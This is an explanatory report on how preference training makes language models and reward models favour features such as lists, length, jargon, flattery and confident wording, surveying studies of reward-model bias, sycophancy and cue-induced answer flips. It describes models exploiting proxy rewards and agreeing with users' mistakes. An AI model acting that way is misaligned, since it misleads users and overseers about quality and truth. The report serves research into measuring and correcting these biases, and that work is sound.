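# How writing style sways the choices of preference-trained language models

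## Preference training and models that choose

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers train the model to produce answers that people, or another model used in their place, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Chatbots trained this way now also pick the web pages that a search answer cites, recommend one kettle out of forty, rank job applicants and select software tools for a task. In each case the model chooses among texts, and their writers often gain if it picks theirs.

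Many experiments show that the wording of an option affects a model's choice even when the option itself stays the same. There is less evidence that preference training causes this. A model could also have learned to favor confident claims from the web pages in its first round of training, many of which are advertising.

### From predicting text to pleasing readers

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been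 through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Instruction training is the first of those later stages. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the base model, still by next-token prediction, to respond in the same way. Most accounts treat the recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, as standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them write example answers. The dataset for this stage held about 13,000 prompts.

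Next, the contractors ranked answers that the model had written to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, on the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would like the answer. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

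The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times its size. A new group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues still caution that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. If that group shared a quirk of taste, it became part of the training signal.

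Much of what a model learns from comparisons is style. Lambert contrasts an early model's reply to a question about sleeping better, which was a single plain sentence, with a modern reply that has headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. This is partly because instruction training pushes the model, token by token, towards one fixed example, while RLHF works on the whole response and also marks which responses to avoid. Warmth and layout are properties of a whole response, so comparisons can reward them even where nobody could write down a rule for them. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Developers now also often have a language model make some of the judgements that contractors used to make.

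### The arithmetic of a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an item is e raised to the power of its reward r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

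The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the layout of one answer then adds 0.5 to its reward, its chance rises to about 62%, because the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the rewards that make the human choices most probable. This means minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Suppose that, among pairs where only one answer contains a list, the answer with the list wins 62 times in 100, and that the reward model has no other information about the answers. The best fit is then a bonus of about 0.5 for lists. The bonus is the same whether the raters liked lists or the better answers merely tended to have them. In *Flattery, Fluff,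 and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that reward models overvalued vague and jargon-laden answers, among other things. Because the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want, it can learn to write in ways that earn such bonuses.

All of this concerns the answers a model writes. The InstructGPT recipe was not designed to train a model to choose between two product pages. A model that has learned to write lists may also favour lists in other people's texts, but only separate evidence can show whether it does.

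### Where models choose among interested texts

Answer engines are search services that write a reply and cite sources for it. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a Gemini model in Google's AI Mode splits a query into many smaller searches and writes one response with supporting links. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) puts AI Mode's audience at more than a billion people a month. Site owners want to be among the links, partly because conventional results may get fewer clicks when an AI summary appears. The Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that people clicked on a conventional result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. This does not establish that the summaries caused the gap, since the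 two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

Shopping assistants compare and recommend products, and a few can also pay for them. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is the clearest large-scale example. Amazon says it compares products side by side, builds buying guides from features, prices and reviews, buys an item when it reaches a target price and, for some goods from other shops, completes the whole purchase. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reports Amazon's figure of more than 400 million customers over the past 12 months. That figure presumably includes users of Rufus, the assistant's predecessor, because Amazon introduced the new name only in May 2026. It also includes people who asked about a refund or a delivery, so it is weak evidence of how many purchases the assistant decided. Outside agents that shop across many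 stores are a smaller business so far; Amazon's chief executive told analysts in October that few customers do much shopping that way. Even so, 49% of consumers planned to use AI for holiday purchases, according to a National Retail Federation survey reported by Bennett (2026) in *Retail chief calls AI 'magic' as shoppers turn to chatbots*.

The third setting is screening. An employer can have a model rank résumés, and a conference or a research assistant can have one sort papers. People who write résumés and abstracts have an obvious interest in the outcome. The fourth setting, less visible to the public, is the choice of tools by AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. Agents often find that software in a tool registry, a catalogue with a short description of each tool. The tool's developer usually writes the description, and the agent may have little else to judge by.

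### What counts as a bias

In this report, a bias is a change in choice caused by a feature that does not change the option's worth. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for BiasRecBench, a set of tests in shopping, recruitment and paper review. The tests use cues, which are words, sentences or layout features that an experimenter adds to see whether the choice changes. One cue is a note that a paper's author pledges to save polar bears. The pledge has no bearing on the paper's quality, so a model that selects the paper because of it is biased.

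Bias is harder to identify when a claim is true. Suppose a seller adds "best seller" to the description of a kettle that really is the shop's best-selling kettle. The words don't change the kettle, but they are evidence of its quality, because many people have bought it and bad kettles tend to lose buyers once the reviews come in. A careful shopper who knew nothing else would lean towards it, and a model can reasonably do the same. The bias is only the part of the model's shift towards the kettle that exceeds what this information warrants. That may be most of the shift if the page already shows sales figures, or if the kettle lacks something the user asked for.

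A simple experiment can measure how strongly a model responds to a phrase like "best seller", but it can't by itself show that the response is excessive. When an experimenter adds the phrase to a product picked at random, the claim is worthless, but the model has only the text, which doesn't reveal how the product was picked.

Tang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by building options with a known order of merit. In their shopping task, the best product meets every requirement in the user's query and each rival misses exactly one. In recruitment, the best candidate satisfies three criteria and the others two. They attach the cue to one of the weaker options. If the model switches to that option, it has made a mistake by the task's own criteria, even if the cue is a true claim about popularity. The approach works less well for some other cues, such as one that rewrites a résumé to include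 a degree from MIT and a leading job at Google. Tang and colleagues treat the candidate's quality as unchanged because they made up the credentials, but a human recruiter who couldn't check them would also be swayed by them.

Prompt injection is a security attack in which a text contains a command to the model, such as a fake system message ordering it to select a particular item. It is a different subject from wording that makes an option look better.

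### How researchers measure the effect

A model might choose products with long descriptions more often because makers of good products take more trouble over their descriptions, not because it prefers length. Researchers therefore use counterfactual pairs, two texts that differ in one feature and are otherwise the same. A short cue is easy to add or leave out, but a feature such as jargon runs through the whole text and needs a rewrite, which can change other things by accident. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any general traces of the rewriter should appear in both. They also collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature, to check whether people shared the model's preferences.

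Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and it can hide the effect of a cue or imitate one. Experimenters usually correct for it by running each comparison in both orders. Suppose a model picks the product with the cue 75% of the time when that product is listed first and 55% when it is listed second. The average is 65%, so the effect of the cue is 15 points above an even 50%, and the 20-point gap between the two orders is position bias. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) examined skincare recommendations by three commercial models. Over 14,395 trials, list position accounted for 6.5% of the variance in rankings, product data such as price and ratings for 82.4%, and brand name for 1.2%. These shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor, so they do not carry over directly to a real shop.

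The basic measure is the pick rate, the share of trials in which the model chooses a given option. Models answer with some randomness, which is why researchers repeat each trial; Chu and Hou ran 20 to 30 repetitions per condition. A pick rate means little without its baseline. With two equal options the baseline is 50%, and with ten it is 10%. In one of their experiments Chu and Hou listed one real skincare brand with nine invented ones, all with the same price, rating, review count and ingredient description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, ten times its fair share. (Even this is not plainly an error, since a known name is some evidence about a product when everything else is equal.)

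Two common measures of a change in pick rate are the difference in percentage points and the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio is the odds with the cue divided by the odds without it. A rise from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both ten percentage points, but the first has an odds ratio of 2.25 and the second has one of 1.5. The odds ratio also differs from the ratio of pick rates, which is 2 for the first rise.

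Odds ratios fit the Bradley-Terry formula well, because under that formula the odds that A beats B are e raised to the difference in reward. A bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65, whatever the starting odds. The change in percentage points, however, depends on the starting probability. The same bonus lifts an option from 50% to 62%, from 10% to about 15.5%, and from 90% to just under 94%. A cue can therefore seem weaker in one study than in another merely because the options were further apart to begin with. Some researchers avoid both scales and express the effect as a price-equivalent, the price premium that would cancel it.

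## What reward models reward besides quality

A reward model can give higher scores to answers with any feature that the chosen answers in its training data tend to share, including features that people didn't want or didn't notice.

### How a mild tilt becomes a habit

People comparing answers tend to prefer some kinds of writing. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven sets of comparisons for these preferences without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a small neural network to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, had a language model describe each feature, and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning when length stayed the same. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 percentage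 points. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

Some preferences depend on who is judging. Reddit users favored slang and answers without hedging, while the raters behind the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disliked informality. PRISM's raters also preferred neutral answers to ones that asserted definite opinions. Developers often mix such datasets, which may partly cancel out opposite preferences. But preferences for direct answers that kept to the topic and for structured layout over paragraphs recurred across datasets, so mixing is unlikely to remove them.

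The French government runs a similar arena with more than 250,000 votes. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) say that features such as greater length, more confidence and emojis may win votes for an answer even when its information is no better, though they did not measure the effect. They argue that many such preferences come from ordinary human judgement rather than rating mistakes, in which case hiring more careful raters would help only a little.

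Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which is used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula would fit that rate best by adding about 0.64 to the structured answer's score.

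The raters' preference was mild, since they passed over the structured answer in a third of cases. But while raters' votes vary, a reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, and the answer with the higher score always wins. If two answers are identical except that one has a list, a bonus of 0.64 makes the one with the list win every time, as would a bonus of 0.01. If the answers differ in other ways too, the one with the list still wins unless those differences count against it by more than 0.64.

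Preference data also doesn't record why raters chose an answer. In the same sample, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues later showed people pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the majority chose the answer with jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. The researchers suggest that jargon is more noticeable when it is isolated. It may also be that, in ordinary data, answers with technical terms are often better informed, and raters choose them for the information. Either way, the reward model can learn to favor jargon. Length presents the same problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones. They argue that reward models rely on several such features at once because each carries some real information about quality.

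Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that a reward model can learn to favor formatting from very little data. They trained a reward model on a dataset from which they had removed every comparison containing a list. They then tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed. The version with the list won 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added training pairs in which the answer with the list always won. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the dataset, or at most about 100 pairs, the win rate rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it reached 77.5%, and doubling that share added only two points. For bold type, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 88% when the added pairs made up 0.7% of the dataset.

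These added pairs were cleaner than real data. They differed only in layout, they all pointed the same way, and no other pair contradicted them. A real tilt of 65.5% comes with many contrary examples, so the experiment shows how easily a reward model picks up a consistent signal, but not how much an inconsistent one would affect it. The starting value for bold type is only just distinguishable from 50% with 200 pairs. If the difference is real, the reward model slightly favored bold text without having seen any in these comparisons. That preference could have come from the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues built it on, which had already been through instruction and preference training.

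The last step is to train a language model for high rewards. Zhang and colleagues did this with four of their reward models, and all four resulting language models used more bold type and lists than the model they started from, even the one trained with the reward model that had received no added pairs. A model in training can add a list to almost any answer more easily than it can improve the content, so even a small bonus for lists leads it to use more of them.

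### One feature at a time

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) devised the method of rewriting twice that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to isolate a feature, and used an experiment on typos to show why the second rewrite is needed. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, a feature that should not affect the reward. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o was asked to make it begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites lacked typos, so comparing them isolated the effect of the vowel, which was zero.

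The method works if the rewriter makes the same stray changes in both directions and if the effect of those changes simply adds to the effect of the feature. Neither condition is guaranteed, but the results are more believable than those from a single rewrite.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to study five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For flattery, the rewriter was told to validate the user's view and echo the user's language without overdoing it. The 100 queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The flattery queries each expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness queries asked about research on language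 processing. They tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which are general language models asked to pick the better answer.

They used two measures. Let Δsᵢ be the reward of the version with the feature minus the reward of the version without it, for pair i out of N. Let hᵢ be 1 if the majority of the three human raters preferred the version with the feature, and 0 otherwise. The expression 1[Δsᵢ > 0] equals 1 when the reward model prefers the version with the feature, and 0 when it doesn't. Then:

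Skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

Miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ |

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature. The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer that version, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree, and its ideal is zero. A model can have the right skew and still be badly miscalibrated if, for example, it prefers versions with lists as often as people do but in different pairs.

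Reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time. People preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. But reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Reward models also chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Across all five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

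A reward model can overvalue a feature without favoring it, as happened with jargon. These models were close to indifferent to it, picking it 47.5% of the time, while people mostly disliked it and picked it only 20.9% of the time. The models' choices also had little to do with people's choices on the same pairs. They disagreed in more than 50% of pairs, compared with the about 49% expected if their choices were unrelated.

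A similar calculation makes the agreement on lists less impressive. Two judges who each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, regardless of the question, would disagree on about 19% of pairs, only slightly more than the observed 15%. People and reward models both favor lists, but this small difference is weak evidence that they agree on when a list is useful.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how well the amount of each feature predicted the winner. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward model clearly favored these features on their own, while people slightly disliked them. The training data is a plausible source of this difference, given the tilts towards structure and jargon in the Skywork sample. The comparison can't prove it, because the people who judged these pairs were not the ones who had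 labeled the training data. Reward models also start out as language models and may keep some biases from that earlier training.

People preferred flattering answers about 50% of the time. The reward models did so at about the same rate or slightly less often, while the LLM judges did so about 75% to 85% of the time. An LLM judge that replaces human raters would pass this preference on to the models it helps train.

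A reward model that prefers flattery at a normal rate can still agree with users too much. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) took questions whose answers a reward model could rank correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five reward models tested sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. In this test, agreeing with the user meant contradicting a known fact, while in most of the flattery pairs agreement was a matter of tone.

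The human figures come from small samples. Excluding ties and split votes left 89 length pairs, so the human rate of 33.7% has a margin of error of about ten points, though it is still well below the models' 60.1%. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expert knowledge, and they knew what they were testing. Those pairs differ in content as well as style, since one version touches on many aspects of the topic and the other goes into one of them. All the queries were in English, and none was part of a longer conversation.

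### Doubt and length in newer reward models

The Skywork models in that study date from 2024. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were newer than the Skywork models, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a public ranking of such models. The fifth dates from 2023 and was built on a language model called DeBERTa.

The test of doubt used multiple-choice questions from four collections, which covered school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Some answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the others were stated plainly. A reward model may reasonably score a plain right answer above a hesitant right one. But both should score above any wrong answer, and a hesitant wrong answer should score above a plain wrong one, because the hedge gives the reader a reason to doubt it.

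Reward models tended to penalize expressions of doubt, even in right answers. On average, they ranked a right answer above a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer expressed doubt. The top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, did worst on school mathematics, where it preferred the hesitant right answer to the confident wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it chose the hesitant one 0.7% of the time. But on one collection with especially plausible wrong answers, a reward model from the research institute AllenAI preferred the hesitant version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

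Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would give "high" the top score mainly on questions where it can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The correlation between the top-scoring label and this ability was 0.35 for the best model and nearly zero for the oldest.

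Human ratings may explain part of this, because the HH-RLHF raters marked down uncertain answers. But the feature Movva and colleagues found in those ratings combines uncertainty with deflection, so the raters may have objected to evasion rather than honest doubt. A reward model might still learn to penalize both.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length on school mathematics problems, which suit the test because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. They had a Llama model solve each problem many times and kept one right solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the right solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. Each reward model compared the wrong solution with the short right one and, separately, with the long right one. If only correctness mattered, the reward model would be equally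 accurate in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short right answer | Accuracy, long right answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

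*Results from Fein and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are for school mathematics; the last is an average over four collections of questions.*

The older model could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. Its 83.7% in the second column comes from a preference for long answers, which were the right ones in this test. The four newer models were much better at recognizing right solutions, but all of them lost accuracy when the right solution was long. The AllenAI model lost 25 points and preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one in almost half of cases. AllenAI and Skywork had used training data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and this seems to have overcorrected.

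Some dislike of the long versions is understandable, since the instruction asked for much more explanation and at least two to three times the length, and a reader might well find the result tedious. That would justify ranking a padded correct solution below a short correct one, but hardly below a wrong one.

Reward models don't reliably favor longer answers. A model from 2023 did, but its successors did not on the same problems, because developers had noticed the bias and trained against it. Other biases could reverse in the same way once developers start to correct them. Not all of them fade with time, though. The newer models penalized expressions of doubt two to three times as heavily as the 2023 model did.

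Even the direction of the length effect depends on the kind of text. On RewardBench 2, which has more varied prompts and answers that were not deliberately padded, all five models tended to give longer answers higher rewards. The correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the oldest model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Differences between prompts could explain part of this, since some questions may call for long answers and also receive high rewards. When Fein and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt in another dataset, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only about 0.10.

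### How much of length bias is a bias

*BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses "independent of response quality". It is hard to tell whether a preference is independent of quality, because longer answers often contain more content. Reber and colleagues compared their own rewriting method with the simple method of taking the difference between the average rewards for long and short answers. The simple method gave much larger effects of length for several leading reward models. They concluded that much of the reported length bias may be an artifact of how it was measured.

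In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the quality that a judge sees in an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, a statistical quantity that grows as an answer adds varied content to what the question already contains. On this view, length helps an answer only by making room for more information.

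The simplest test repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the original, so length alone did not determine its choice. It also preferred ordinary answers to ones full of broad, unrelated details, even though both contained similar amounts of information.

Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer the same 805 prompts at five different lengths and compared each set with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers of about 146 words to 47.3% at 355 words, 62.6% at 541 and 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. The information measure was still rising at 913 words, so information alone can't explain the fall. Hu and colleagues attribute it to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency in very long answers. That may be right, but they didn't measure desirability separately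 here. If every result that information can't explain is attributed to desirability, the theory is hard to refute.

In a study with 25 professionals and researchers, people largely shared the models' preference for longer answers. They preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4, and chose concise answers 10.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4. Ten reward models also gave the detailed answers the highest average scores and the concise ones the lowest.

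People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. The difference is probably in what the extra words contained. Hu and colleagues asked for comprehensive answers that covered all relevant aspects, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked the rewriter to make an answer longer without changing anything else, which leaves little to add except padding. The reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred the padded answers 60.1% of the time, and this 26-point gap from the human raters is the part of their preference for length that is most clearly a bias.

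## Whether preference training causes the biased choices

The biases of reward models carry over into what language models write. It is less clear whether they also affect how language models choose among texts written by others. Comparisons of models before and after tuning show that tuning often changes their choices a great deal. But few of these comparisons separate preference training from instruction training, and none varies the wording of a product description.

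### What the formula for RLHF predicts

A language model trained only to raise its reward could drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was after instruction training. Training then tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging. The best possible model under this rule has an exact formula, which appears in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

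π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives that answer, and π*(y | x) is the probability of that answer after ideal training. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Z(x) is the total of the other terms over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

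Suppose the reference model answers a question with a plain paragraph 80% of the time and with a list 20% of the time. The paragraph has a reward of 1.0, the list has a reward of 1.5, and β is 0.5. The exponential terms are e² (about 7.39) for the paragraph and e³ (about 20.09) for the list. Multiplying them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 5.91 and 4.02. The trained model therefore writes a list about 40% of the time, which is 4.02/(5.91 + 4.02). If β were 0.1, it would write a list 97% of the time. At 0.02, which one experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used, a list is almost certain under the formula, although a real training run may stop well short of that.

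Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore produce different language models if one spreads its scores more widely. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a way of updating a belief, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

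In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the formula to show that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the reference model's own answers. If β is large, this happens when answers with the trait have a higher average reward than answers without it. If β is small, a few very high-reward answers with the trait can make it more common even when its average reward is lower.

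Researchers tested this on agreement with a user's mistake. For each question, they collected 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing answers received a higher average reward. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per question grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favored it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

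Real training follows the formula only loosely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that, on common datasets, most leading preference-trained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs. The formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### From writing to choosing

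The reward in the formula is for y, the text the model writes. When a shopper asks a model to pick one of two kettles, the descriptions are part of the prompt x, and the answer y may be just "Kettle B". A bonus for lists in y has no effect here, because neither "Kettle A" nor "Kettle B" contains a list. The formula predicts a biased choice only if the reward model scores "Kettle B" higher because kettle B's description contains a list. Experiments that score finished answers don't test whether it does.

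There are several ways it could happen. Raters may have preferred recommendations with emphatic reasons, and an emphatic description supplies such reasons ready-made. Or the language model may learn a general standard of good writing and apply it to whatever it reads. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this idea some support. It rearranges the formula to recover a reward from the model's own probabilities:

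r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

In this sense, every preference-trained model contains a reward model. But the recovered reward measures how much training raised the model's chance of writing a given text. Training can make a model more likely to write a boastful sentence without making it more likely to choose the product the sentence describes.

A third possibility is that training makes a model respond more strongly to everything in its prompt, useful or not. A phrase could then sway the model more easily even if no reward model had ever favored that phrase.

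### Base and tuned models given the same cues

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. In the simplest of the seven cues, the user says they believe the answer is C. One cue adds an irrelevant argument, and another adds an irrelevant but true fact. Three others put misleading worked examples before the question. The examples have wrong answers in one of these cues and share an accidental pattern in the other two. The last cue is a fake earlier turn in which the model appears to have chosen the wrong answer.

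Both versions of each model received the same prompts. A question counted as a flip if the model answered it correctly without the cue but chose the cue's letter when the cue was present.

| Family | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 49.8% |
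| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54.4% | 23.6% |

*Counts from Gupta and colleagues. The rates are calculated from those counts: flips as a share of the questions on which the model either flipped or kept its right answer.*

In four families, the base model flipped only 0.2% to 4% as many answers as its tuned version. These raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the base models answered far fewer questions correctly and so had fewer right answers to lose. The flip rates correct for this, and they are still about eight times as high for the tuned models in the Mistral and OLMo families, and more than a hundred times as high in the Llama family.

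Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer format. The models were supposed to answer with a single letter, but after a misleading argument the four base models rarely gave a usable one. A base model that hardly follows instructions may also ignore hints, which would look like resistance to bias.

The Qwen base model flipped more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter the base model's training text and to write some of it, so the base model may have picked up the habits of tuned models before it was tuned. They couldn't test this explanation. If it is right, base models trained on a lot of chatbot output are poor evidence of what a model is like before tuning.

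Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states. These are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from text and uses to compute its answer. For each cue, they averaged the hidden states from the prompts where the model flipped, and separately from those where it kept the right answer. They subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction in the space of hidden states. They then steered the model by subtracting a multiple of this direction just before it answered, choosing a strength that left at least 90% of right answers intact.

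Steering restored the right answer in 7% of flipped cases for Llama and up to 20% for Qwen, while a random direction of the same strength restored under 5%. The direction therefore helps produce the errors and isn't just a marker of hard questions, but it is far from the whole cause, since at least 80% of the errors remained. Each cue also had its own direction, which corrected that cue's errors better than another cue's direction did on the two models where the researchers compared them. This counts against the idea that tuning simply strengthens one general tendency to follow the context, though it doesn't rule out a broader change of that kind.

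Gupta and colleagues use the term "alignment tuning" for both instruction and preference training, but the developers of OLMo-2 released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction training, before any preference training. (The base figure is lower than in the table because it also counts questions where the cue led the model to some third answer.) The internal directions after instruction training were already close to those of the final model. So in the one family that Gupta and colleagues tested stage by stage, most of the susceptibility appeared during instruction training. Preference training could still have contributed indirectly, if other preference-trained models wrote some of the instruction examples.

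All of these models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In a pilot where the models reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the original one. The cues came from the user or the conversation, not from descriptions of the options, so the results apply to product pages only by analogy.

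### The case for pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in every resulting model, including the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% death rate.

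Models that shared a base model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data, so the base model explains the biases better than the instruction data does. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separates the models cleanly. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two instruction datasets showed the same pattern.

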